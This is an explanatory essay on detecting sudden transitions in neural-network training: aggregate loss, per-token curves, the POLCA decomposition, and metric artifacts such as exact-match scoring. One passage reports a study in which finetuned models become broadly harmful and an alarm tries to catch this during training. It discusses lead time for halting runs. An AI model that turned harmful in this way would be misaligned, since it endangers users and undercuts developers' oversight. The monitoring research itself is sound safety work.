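# Whether sudden changes in the training of small models show only under tailored metrics, and what follows for monitoring training runs

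## Training curves, sudden changes and what can see them

Training a neural network means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs match a large collection of examples. At each step of a training run, the software feeds the network a batch of examples, measures the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A run repeats this many thousands of times. A language model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a text from the tokens before it, so engineers often give the length of a run in tokens instead of steps. At intervals, the software saves a checkpoint, which is a complete copy of the weights. Anyone who later studies the middle of the run has only these checkpoints and the numbers logged during training to work from.

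The error usually falls smoothly during training. But small networks sometimes acquire an ability, or reorganize part of their internal computation, within a short stretch of training while the error curve looks ordinary. Researchers study these changes in small models because they can save hundreds of checkpoints, repeat the run with a different seed (the random number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the data) and examine how the finished network works internally. The people who could use the results most run large models and can do little of this. They want to know which measurement reveals a sudden change, and whether any does so beforehand.

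### What the usual curves record

The error that training reduces goes by the name of loss. For a language model it is the average surprise at the next token, which Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, define in the usual way, as a mean over texts and over positions within each text:

$$\ell(w) = \frac{1}{n(K-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} -\ln p_w\big(t^i_{k+1} \mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\big)$$

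Here $w$ stands for the weights, $n$ for the number of texts, $K$ for the number of tokens in each text, and $p_w$ for the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 nats if the probability was one half, and 10.8 nats if the model spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens. Raising $e$ to the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. In the run that *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes, a Brazilian-Portuguese language model's training loss fell from 11.41 nats to 2.48, and its final loss on held-out text was 2.07, a perplexity of 7.96.

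Developers track held-out loss (also called validation or test loss) because a network can memorise its training examples. If the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss rises, the network is overfitting, which means it is learning accidental features of those examples. Manacá's held-out loss never turned upward and was still falling at the end of training, so its developers concluded that more text would probably have lowered it further. Training and held-out loss are both aggregate losses, averaged over many separate predictions.

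The other common curve is accuracy, the share of answers that are right, which is a coarser measure than loss. If the probability of the correct answer climbs from 1% to 30% while some wrong answer stays at 40%, the loss on that question drops by more than 3 nats but accuracy does not change.

Engineers watch these curves because doing so takes almost no extra computation and reveals faults. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open language model, lists three signals that its developers tracked: spikes in the loss, the norm of the gradient (the size of the correction computed from each batch) and the norm of the parameters. They counted a spike when the loss was more than 5 units above its recent level, on a scale set by its recent variability. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a later family of models with up to 375 billion parameters, reports the same spike score for every run, with restarts and rollbacks as the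 remedy. Other teams also run benchmarks during training. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), on an 11-billion-parameter model for European languages, describes testing checkpoints on Polish and English benchmarks, using separate machines to avoid slowing the run. It reports that a falling score usually indicated a fault in the data and seldom recovered.

These tools are designed to detect damage. Their alarms go off when the loss jumps or a benchmark score drops, whereas a new ability lowers the loss, which was already falling. Even a visible irregularity is hard to interpret. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* points out that a bump in the loss can come from a batch of gibberish or from the arrival of a basic ability, and that the two can't be told apart from the curve.

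### What counts as a transition

A transition is a change in a model's behaviour or internal structure that takes up a small part of the training run, whatever the loss curve does meanwhile. The literature also has "breakthrough", "phase transition", "break" and "emergence"; *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) uses all four interchangeably and supplies a formula for dating one:

$$\mathrm{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\,\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

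To date a sudden change in a metric $f$, one can find the step where its change over the next $\Delta$ steps most exceeds its change over the last $\Delta$ steps. For a rising metric such as accuracy, this is where the climb begins; for a loss, one has to flip the sign first. The formula picks a step for any curve, even one with no sudden change, so its result doesn't prove that a transition occurred.

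Researchers also use "emergence" to describe an ability that a larger finished model has and a smaller one lacks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats model size and training time as separate axes along which an ability can appear. The transitions discussed here occur over training time, within a single run.

Grokking is one of two examples that dominate the small-model literature. It occurs when a network generalises to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps, but it took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half and showed very little sign of generalisation before step 100,000.

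The other example is the induction head. In a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, attention heads move information between positions in a text. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports that such heads formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same window in which the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text.

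Grokking and the formation of induction heads both show on ordinary curves. Grokking is a jump in held-out accuracy, so only someone who plots the training curve alone would miss it. Induction heads leave a small bump in the training loss, where it falls more steeply. The change is much clearer in a simpler task. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a network that has to choose the right label from its context, and its loss drops to nearly zero just as the induction circuit forms. Other sudden changes may not be visible on these curves. Olsson and colleagues remark that the emergence of arithmetic, for instance, would be "microscopic on the loss curve", because the curve averages the loss over many thousands of tokens.

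The same mechanism can also form abruptly in one model and gradually in another. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compared models with about a billion parameters and tracked a second change, in which attention heads come to place much of their attention on the first token of the text. In one model the change was sharp and reached its halfway point at 264 billion tokens. In a model with a different architecture, trained on the same data, it was gradual and reached its halfway point at 419 billion tokens. A sharp transition in a small model is therefore weak evidence that the same mechanism will form sharply in a large one.

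Nor do changes inside a network have to keep time with changes in what it does. Behaviour can jump while the machinery grows slowly: Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that the circuit responsible for generalisation had been building up well before test accuracy rose. On this picture the visible jump is, as *From Approximation to Emergence* has it, "a delayed readout of a slow internal change". Information can also be present before the model uses it. For all eight tasks in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activations could pick out the correct answer at checkpoints where the network itself could not yet give it. (The classifier does some learning of its own, so this shows that the information was there and no more.)

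An internal metric can also change sharply while the loss stays nearly flat. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that during the training of Steerling-8B, a language model designed for interpretability, one of four internal metrics stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the final third, long after the held-out loss had levelled off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in behaviour or representations, without assuming that the two change together or that either change is discontinuous.

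### Four kinds of instrument

The measurements on offer differ mainly in how much the observer has to know beforehand.

Aggregate curves (training and held-out loss and accuracy) are available in every run and respond to changes that affect a large share of the data.

Splitting the loss by example takes little more work, because the loss is an average of per-example losses, which only need to be saved. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) follow each example's loss through training and group the examples whose losses fall at the same time. They call this a bottom-up search because nobody has to name a skill first, but someone has to work out afterwards what the examples in each group have in common.

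Researchers design a tailored metric to measure a particular capability or mechanism they suspect is there. To track the use of context, Olsson and colleagues subtract the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, which cancels much of what is unrelated to context. The size of that gap went from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 within their window, a much clearer signal than the bump in the overall loss. A progress measure is a tailored metric computed on the network's internals to track a mechanism as it forms. It requires the most knowledge of all because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive one by taking apart the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints.

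General measures are computed from weights, activations or outputs without an account of how the network solves its task. They can show that something has changed without showing what. The best-studied is the local learning coefficient, which estimates how fast the volume of low-loss weights around the current ones grows as the permitted loss increases, and is used to gauge the model's complexity. Hoogland and colleagues used its plateaus to divide the training of a 3-million-parameter language model into stages. Other general measures track how the weights move, and *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) reports reorganisations in particular layers that the loss curve alone does not locate.

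The last two kinds can overlap. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* uses a general formula to estimate how many dimensions the activations effectively occupy, and applies it to data from one task at a time. This estimate can be computed without knowing the mechanism, but only after someone has decided which task to look at.

### Three claims in one question

Whether sudden changes show only under tailored metrics is really three claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others:

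1. Some transitions do not show in the aggregate curves.
2. Only tailored metrics show them.
3. Some measurement shows them in advance.

One well-documented case is enough to show that aggregate curves can miss transitions, as long as the account specifies the curve and its resolution, since grokking is hidden in one curve and obvious in another. The claim that transitions show only under tailored metrics is much stronger. It is false if splitting the results by example, or using a general measure, reveals even one transition that the curves missed and nobody had already identified. If true, it would have the worst consequences, because monitoring would cover only the capabilities that someone had thought to test for. Tailored metrics can also mislead, because all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. A jump that appears under only one metric may therefore be an artifact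 of that metric.

Advance notice does not follow from either of the other two. An instrument may show a transition beautifully and show it too late.

### Detection and warning

Detecting a transition means recognising it from measurements that already include it, whereas warning of one means raising an alarm before it happens, using only earlier measurements. The formula for dating a break can only detect transitions, because it needs the metric's value $\Delta$ steps later.

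Testing a warning requires stricter rules, such as those in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026). The event is the first time behaviour crosses a fixed threshold. The forecaster sees only the log up to the present and may raise one alarm. The lead time is the number of steps from alarm to event, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative runs, in which the capability never appears, that trigger the alarm. Both figures are necessary because an alarm raised at the start of every run would have a long lead time but would also go off in every negative run. It is also necessary to distinguish ranking runs by timing from giving early notice. In Howe's small language models, a rule based on the loss ranked the runs as well as an internal signal did, but it gave only 50 steps of notice, while the internal signal gave 975.

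An alarm can detect a change accurately but be almost useless as an advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested such an alarm on models that become broadly harmful during further training on a narrow dataset. The alarm fired when the predicted rate of harmful behaviour passed 6%, and the event it was meant to detect was the measured rate passing 6%. It never fired in a run that stayed benign to the end. In the 24 runs where both the alarm and the event occurred, they coincided 16 times, and the alarm came early 4 times and late 4 times, for a mean lead of 0.4 steps.

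The difference between detecting a sudden change and having warning of it matters most to someone who must judge, during a run, whether a capability is about to appear. Barez and colleagues argue that if an ability can arrive within a small amount of further training, tests of the current checkpoint give limited assurance about the final model. Detecting the change promptly still allows that person to stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Advance warning would also allow them to save checkpoints more often, prepare the right tests and restrict access to the model before it has the ability. How much notice they need depends on how long these steps take. For example, a warning 50 training steps ahead is too late if the evaluation takes as long as 500.

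The interval between evaluations also limits which changes can be seen. The Steerling-8B run had its broad evaluation once every 50 billion tokens. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues studied were in place by 5 billion tokens, and two of the billion-parameter models in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* had their full induction circuits at 20 to 23 billion. On the Steerling-8B schedule, changes that early would have ended before the first broad evaluation, and no metric used then could have shown when they happened.

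## How an averaged loss hides a sudden change, and how splitting it by example shows one

Suppose that a language model learns, within a few hundred steps, to do something that matters for one token in a thousand. Its loss on those tokens falls by 5 nats, which means that the probability it gives to the right token goes up about 150-fold. The average over all tokens falls by

$$0.001 \times 5 = 0.005 \text{ nats.}$$

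If the average loss would have fallen by 0.02 nats over the same steps anyway, it now falls by 0.025. On a plot of the whole run this is a slightly steeper stretch, and the noise from one batch to the next will usually hide it. Measuring the loss on a fixed held-out set removes that noise, but nobody knows how fast the loss would have fallen without the new skill, which is needed to pick out the extra 0.005 nats.

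The drop in average loss equals the share of tokens affected times the drop on each. A skill that lowers the loss by 5 nats per token must therefore affect 2% of all tokens to lower the average by 0.1 nats. Induction heads leave a visible bump in the loss curve, presumably because so much text repeats itself. Most skills affect a smaller share of tokens, and Barez and colleagues warn against treating a steady decline in loss as evidence that no transition took place.

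### How many sudden steps make a smooth curve

It is less obvious that a network could learn *everything* in sudden steps and still have a smooth loss curve. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, work out how this could happen. They suppose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta, and that a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help with many tokens and others with very few. Ranked from the most useful down, the $k$-th helps with a randomly chosen token with probability

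$$p_k = \frac{1}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant that sets how quickly usefulness falls off, and $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is there only to make the probabilities add up to 1. The network learns the most useful quanta first. If the loss on a token is $b$ before the network has the quantum it needs and $a$ afterwards, the average loss with $n$ quanta in place is

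$$L_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n} a\,p_k + \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} b\,p_k \;\approx\; a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

Learning the $k$-th quantum lowers the average loss by $(b-a)\,p_k$. These drops shrink as $k$ grows, and their sum is very close to a smooth power law. Deriving a curve over training time requires one more assumption, that the number of training steps needed to learn a quantum is proportional to $1/p_k$. After $S$ steps the network has then learned about $S^{1/(\alpha+1)}$ quanta, and the loss above its floor shrinks as $S^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

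Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure, containing 500 tasks. Each input is a string of bits, in which one block identifies the task and the other 100 bits are random. The network has to tell whether three of those random bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and each task uses a different three. Task frequencies follow the formula above with $\alpha = 0.4$. In a small network with one hidden layer, the loss on each task plateaued and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the mean loss fell smoothly.

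With these settings, the most common task makes up about a third of the examples, and the hundredth most common about one in 1,800. Guessing between odd and even gives a loss of 0.69 nats, so learning the first task lowers the mean loss by about 0.24 nats, which is easy to see. Learning the hundredth lowers it by only 0.0004 nats. Averaging therefore hides the learning of rare skills, which in this model are also learned late.

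Rare tasks took longer, but the number of steps grew as $p_k^{-0.81}$ rather than $p_k^{-1}$, as the quantisation model predicts. The mean loss therefore fell faster than predicted, with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantisation model usually underestimates this exponent. The paper proposes other models of how skills follow one another, but does not claim that any of them fully describes scaling.

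*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) repeats the demonstration with 64 parity tasks and adds 32 tasks that each need two skills, one of the task's own and one shared with another task. The loss on such a task can fall in two steps, first to a middling level when the network learns the task's own skill, and again when it learns the shared one. So even the loss on a single kind of input can be a sum of several steps, and with twenty steps instead of two it would look like a gradual decline.

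All this depends on the strong assumptions that the quanta are discrete, that the network learns them in order of usefulness, that none depends on another, and that each token needs at most one. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects to the assumption of independence, arguing that skills build on each other and that the quantisation model leaves those dependencies largely unexplored. Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of quanta might make more sense.

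They also checked the model against real language, using about 10 million tokens and a family of finished models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters (not counting the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors). The loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most it improved at several. They call the latter tokens polygenic, a term from genetics, meaning that many quanta contribute to the prediction. This explanation reconciles the gradual curves with the hypothesis, but the curves don't confirm it, because a process with no discrete steps would produce them too. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge this, and say their riskiest assumption was probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete. They also had only one run at each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

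The model shows that a smooth loss curve can hide any number of jumps. Finding out whether a given curve hides any requires examining the individual losses that were averaged.

### When the average does show a transition

In some runs, splitting the loss by example is unnecessary. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained a four-layer transformer on sequences of up to 200 small equations of the form "xy = z". The letters stand for elements of a finite group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. The software reassigns the letters at random for every sequence, so the model can't memorise what "x" means and has to work it out from the earlier equations in the sequence.

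The training loss fell in clear stages, with drops and plateaus in the same order across seeds and configurations. The model first learned where the equals signs and commas go. These make up two of every five tokens, and a uniform guess over the 18 possible symbols has a loss of 2.9 nats, so getting them right lowers the average loss by more than 1 nat. That is over two hundred times the effect of the rare skill at the start of this section. Next the model learned which letters belong to the same group. The loss then dropped sharply again as the model learned to copy the answer from an earlier occurrence of the same equation, and soon afterwards from the same equation with its two letters swapped.

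The later skills appeared without such a drop, probably because of the data. Todd and colleagues wrote a program for each strategy and counted how many answers in the training data it could produce. The shares below are averages over sequences of different lengths, and each row includes only the answers that the programs in the rows above could not produce.

| Strategy | Share of answers it adds | How it arrived |
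|---|---|---|
| Copying the same equation | 67.9% | Sharp drop in the loss |
| Copying with the letters swapped | 12.1% | Just after, in the same drop |
| Recognising the identity element | 4.2% | Gradually |
| Ruling out impossible answers | 2.7% | Gradually, alongside the identity |
| Chaining equations together | 3.6% | Last, and only in part |

(The identity element is the one that changes nothing, like adding zero.)

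Copying accounts for four fifths of the answers, so the curve mostly reflects copying. But rarity can't fully explain the last three rows, because Todd and colleagues also measured those skills directly, on examples made for each, and the improvement was still gradual. When they tested the model only on questions that copying can't answer, most of which are covered by identity and elimination, accuracy stayed low and then rose abruptly. The same period of learning can therefore count as gradual or abrupt, depending on the measurement and the time axis.

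The loss curve shows when these stages occur, but Todd and colleagues needed seven tailored metrics to identify them. They could write these metrics only because they had already worked out what the finished model does.

### Following single tokens

The simplest way to see what an averaged loss hides is to record the loss on each example separately. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023) trained a 124-million-parameter language model five times with different seeds. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and recorded each checkpoint's loss on the same million held-out tokens, which gave them a million learning curves per run.

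The overall loss declined smoothly, but many of the single-token curves had sudden drops and rises. These changes are more than noise, because the curves recur across runs. A token's curve in one run is typically closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of that run's other curves. The peaks and dips also tend to fall in similar places.

Every batch is a random draw from the same text, and every run shuffles the text differently. Chang and colleagues therefore conclude that if the loss on a token jumps partway through training in all five runs, the examples in that particular batch can't be the reason. They argue that something about the model's state must have made the jump possible at that point, which suggests that some things can be learned only after others.

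They also found that a token's frequency alone explains 76% of the variation in when the model learns it. This fits the quantisation model, in which networks learn frequent skills first, and a gradual account equally well, since more examples mean faster progress in both.

Some of the sudden changes are increases in loss. Chang and colleagues looked at 269 tokens that the models eventually predicted very well but had got much worse at earlier in training, and 92% of these showed an abrupt rise in loss of more than 2.5 bits (1.7 nats) that later reversed. Such a rise need not mean that the model got worse at language. In one example, an advertisement for a software tool called fastlane, the model has to predict "lane" after "handles tedious tasks so fast". Copying the product's name gives the right answer, but a model that has learned how such sentences usually continue may miss it and could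 still be the better model.

Chang and colleagues fitted smoothed curves against the logarithm of the training step, and they widened the gap between checkpoints from 100 steps at the start to 25,000 at the end. On such an axis, a change that looks abrupt late in training may have taken tens of thousands of steps. That is a small part of a million-step run, but it is much slower than a jump within a few hundred steps.

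*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) has a similar collection of a million token curves from language-model pre-training. The curves it displays stay high, fall within a limited stretch of training and then stay low, and the falls come at widely different times. The paper chose these curves by dividing training into ten intervals and picking five "high-signal" examples from each, so they show that such tokens occur throughout training, but not how common they are.

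### POLCA: splitting the loss on a single example

A single token's loss curve can be smooth for the same reason as the average. To get the tens digit of 347 + 285, a model has to find the right two digits, add them and carry the 1 from the column to the right. If it learns these and other skills at different times, the loss on that digit falls in small steps that are hard to tell apart. Kangaslahti and colleagues designed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to get around the same polygenic problem. It splits the loss first by example and then by the direction in which the weights are moving.

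A model with 9 million weights is a point in a space of 9 million dimensions, and training moves it along a path through that space. A direction is a fixed combination of changes to the weights. Suppose that between two checkpoints, movement along one direction lowers the loss on a token by 0.3 nats, while movement along another raises it by 0.3. The loss on that token stays the same, and the two changes are visible only if each direction is measured separately.

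Nine million directions are too many to examine one at a time. Earlier work found that most of the movement in training takes place within a small number of dimensions, called the low-rank training subspace, so Kangaslahti and colleagues look for a few dozen directions that capture it.

**Choosing the basis.** At regular checkpoints they examine the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. They add the direction of greatest curvature (the top eigenvector) to the basis, leaving out anything that lies along directions already in it. In the arithmetic experiment they did this every 200 steps and ended up with 50 directions. The weights only swing back and forth along some of these, so they then discard every direction along which movement did not lower the average loss over the run.

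**Decomposing each example's loss.** For an example $x$, a direction $b$ and two successive checkpoints, the method estimates how much the loss on $x$ changed because of the movement along $b$:

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx s_b(x)\,m_b + c_b(x)$$

Here $s_b(x)$ is the slope of this example's loss along $b$ at the first checkpoint, and $m_b$ is how far the weights moved along $b$ by the second. Slope times distance gives the change in loss. The last term, $c_b(x)$, approximately corrects for curvature and turned out to matter little. Summing these values from the start of training gives a curve for each pair of example and direction, which Kangaslahti and colleagues call the projected loss.

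The clustering step handles one direction at a time. It first drops the examples whose projected loss rose along that direction, which removes about half of them. HDBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups the curves with similar shapes and sets aside those that fit no group. Because each direction has its own clustering, one token can belong to several groups, as it should if predicting it requires several skills.

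**Interpreting the clusters.** Finally, someone has to work out what the examples in a cluster have in common. The difficulty depends on the data and differs a lot between the two experiments.

#### The arithmetic experiment

The first model was a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed it for 10,000 training steps on 1,250 held-out sums, which have 5,000 output digits in total. They knew in advance that a cluster might correspond to a digit's position in the answer or to whether a 1 has to be carried into that position.

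Clustering the 5,000 digits by their ordinary loss curves mostly sorted them by position and did not separate out the carries. For several ways of splitting the loss, the table gives the highest proportion of carries in any one cluster and the proportion of clusters with what the paper calls a hidden breakthrough. A cluster has one if the break formula from the previous section, averaged over the cluster, places the break after step 1,000, by which time the overall loss has gone flat.

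| What the clustering used | Highest proportion of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of each digit | 0.514 | 0.0 |
| Loss change assigned to single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.304 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

The score of 0.514 is about what a cluster unrelated to carrying would get, because 45% to 50% of sums carry a 1 into the tens or the hundreds place when the digits are random. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries and contained 74% of the carries that the algorithm had not set aside.

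Random directions separate out the carries nearly as well as carefully chosen ones, so most of that gain comes from splitting the loss by direction at all. But splitting along random directions reveals hardly any hidden breakthroughs. Those appear only with high-curvature directions, and Kangaslahti and colleagues also attribute them mostly to how they construct the basis. This makes the figure of 0.355 harder to interpret. High-curvature directions may be where the network makes its sudden changes. But the break formula also dates gentle curves, and a cluster counts if its sharpest turn came late, however sharp that turn was, so the figure is weaker evidence of suddenness than its name implies.

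#### The English experiment

The second model had three layers and 40 million parameters, and was trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed 12,600 tokens along 30 directions, of which they discarded 4. Here they had no list of skills to check against, so they tagged each token and the three before it with parts of speech. They called a cluster's label simple if one or two tags were enough to describe 70% of the cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many random groups of tokens would pass the same test.

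The individual clusters are more persuasive. In one, the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and the projected loss drops suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same tokens falls smoothly. Along another direction, one cluster contains noun phrases that rename the noun before them ("Paris, the capital") and another contains phrases that look similar but do not, such as items in a list. When the loss on one falls, the loss on the other rises, as if the model were learning to tell them apart. Clustering the ordinary loss curves of the same tokens found only very early breakthroughs, and only one rather simple skill, finishing a noun made up of several tokens.

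### Do only tailored metrics show transitions?

A sudden change that the aggregate curves miss can show without a metric designed for it, so the claim that it needs one is false as stated. The best evidence is the per-token curves. Chang and colleagues kept a million per-token losses separate instead of averaging them, and found abrupt changes that recurred in five separate runs. They did this without naming a skill, writing a test or looking inside the model.

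POLCA's results are weaker evidence than they appear. The method needs no probe for a particular skill, and it found carrying in the arithmetic task where the plain split by example failed. But Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the clustering settings that gave the best results on that task, and chose high-curvature directions for the same reason. They used the task's labels to judge which results were best, so some knowledge of the task entered through the tuning. The English experiment used similar settings and is the fairer test of searching without such knowledge, but nobody knows the right answer there.

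On the arithmetic task, splitting the loss by example alone revealed no late breakthroughs. Per-token curves alone are likely to reveal changes that dominate some token's loss, but to miss skills whose effect on the loss is always mixed with that of other skills.

### What a split can miss

Both methods need data saved during the run. Per-token curves take little storage. A million losses at 222 checkpoints come to less than a gigabyte, and the software can log them during training without keeping the weights. POLCA needs the weights themselves, saved at short intervals. The arithmetic experiment used values at least every 20 steps and the English one every 200. Kangaslahti and colleagues name the need for frequent checkpoints and the computation required for the Hessian as the main obstacles to using POLCA on larger models, where sparser checkpoints would give the clustering less data. In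 this form, POLCA also can't warn of a sudden change while training is still going on, because it selects directions and examples by whether their loss had gone down by the end of the run, and it groups curves by their whole shape.

The choice of examples matters at least as much. The skill that matters for one token in a thousand would affect about 13 of the 12,600 tokens in the English experiment. The clustering there ignored any group smaller than 300, so POLCA would have missed this skill however suddenly it arrived. Collecting 300 such tokens would require following about 300,000. The skills that POLCA did find affect a few percent of tokens or more, and they were hard to see because they overlap with other skills, not because they are rare. A million tokens, as in Chang's experiment, would include about a thousand that depend on the rarer skill. One could also add rare material to the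 sample, such as chemistry or computer code, but somebody would then have to decide beforehand what to look for, which removes part of the advantage over tailored metrics.

Grokking shows that it also matters whether the examples come from the training data. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026), small networks learn addition modulo 31. During one 7,500-step window, their training loss stays roughly level and their accuracy on the training examples is perfect, while their accuracy on held-out examples climbs to 90%.

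Even a finely split loss reflects only what affects the model's output, so it misses the slow internal build-up that can come before a jump. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) also reports this build-up. Chang and colleagues similarly point out that a model can reach the same loss on a token in different ways, for instance by knowing which words are common or by following the argument of the text. If the model switches from one way to the other, the token's loss curve may not change.

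Naming the clusters afterwards is also a weak point. In the English experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the automatic labels by hand, using the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. They acknowledge that labels based on parts of speech miss many skills a person would recognise. A cluster of tokens that all need some piece of reasoning, but share no grammatical feature, would have gone unnamed. Two skills that the model learns at the same time can end up in one cluster, and a person looking for a shared feature in ten examples is quite likely to find one.

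Michaud and colleagues tried a different way of grouping, which does not need the training history. They took 10,000 tokens that a small trained model predicted well and grouped those whose gradients point in similar directions. Many of the 400 groups made sense, such as one containing tokens where the model continues a sequence of numbers. But when they applied the method to their parity tasks, where they knew the right grouping, it recovered the task frequencies only roughly. The true frequencies fall off with rank as a power of −1.4, while the cluster sizes fell off as a power of about −1.1. So even when the skills are separate, the size of a cluster is a poor guide to how much of the data depends on the skill.

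## How the choice of metric can create or remove a jump

If a jump appears under only one tailored metric, the metric's scoring rule may have created it. If so, the smooth loss curve more accurately showed how the model changed during training.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that small models seem to lack altogether and larger ones suddenly have. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that the error on each token may fall smoothly as models grow, and that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden.

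### Scoring whole answers

Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long and the test uses exact match, which gives 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, and its errors are independent of one another, then for an answer of $L$ tokens

$$\text{exact-match score} \approx p^{L}, \qquad \text{wrong tokens per answer} \approx L\,(1-p)$$

| Per-token accuracy | Exact-match score (ten tokens) | Wrong tokens per answer |
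|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Per-token accuracy rises by 19 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, and the exact-match score by about 80.

A small test adds to the effect. At a per-token accuracy of 0.5, the true score is about 0.001, so a test of 100 questions gives a score of zero about nine times in ten. The model then seems unable to do the task, though it gets half the tokens right.

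Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but the formula still reproduces the shape of the published curves. If all ten tokens depended on a single skill, they would be right or wrong together, and exact match would not distort the results.

Even when token errors are independent, exact match can exaggerate a jump only to a limited extent. If the score on ten-token answers climbs from 1% to 90%, per-token accuracy climbs from 63% to 99% over the same steps. If that took 200 steps of a 100,000-step run, per-token accuracy also rose suddenly, although exact match made the jump look bigger.

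### Model size and training time

To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on four- and five-digit answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. Token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, fell smoothly on the same outputs. With a larger set of problems, even the smallest model scored above chance.

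They also looked at claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of these cases appeared under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Finally, they produced a jump themselves by training image-compressing networks of increasing size. The reconstruction error fell smoothly as size increased, but for some cutoffs, the number of images with an error below the cutoff rose sharply at a particular size.

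The argument so far compares separate models of different sizes. The same arithmetic applies during training, because it makes no difference whether $p$ rises with model size or with training steps. Small tests also cause the same problem, and widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look abrupt, just as a gap between model sizes can. The two largest GPT-3 models, for example, differ 26-fold in size. But the argument also assumes that the underlying error falls smoothly. Across model sizes, this assumption rests on scaling laws, which describe the regular decline of average loss as models grow. Within a training run, Chang and colleagues found that the loss on many individual tokens changes abruptly, so the assumption needs checking for each skill.

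Schaeffer and colleagues don't deny that real jumps exist. They claim only that some of the reported ones come from the analysis.

### Grokking in a linear model

Accuracy can also produce an apparent jump during training, even in a model with no hidden mechanism to discover. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained a linear "student" to copy a fixed linear "teacher". Each multiplies 1,000 random inputs by 1,000 weights and adds up the results. They counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a tolerance $\epsilon$, which makes accuracy a function of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ alone:

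$$\text{accuracy} = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{2\mathcal{L}}}\right)$$

Here erf is the error function, which gives the share of a bell curve within a given distance of its centre. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100 times the tolerance, 25% when it is 10 times, 68% when the two are equal and 95% when the loss is a quarter of the tolerance. Most of the rise in accuracy therefore happens while the loss passes through one narrow range, where Levi and colleagues say "nothing particularly interesting is happening".

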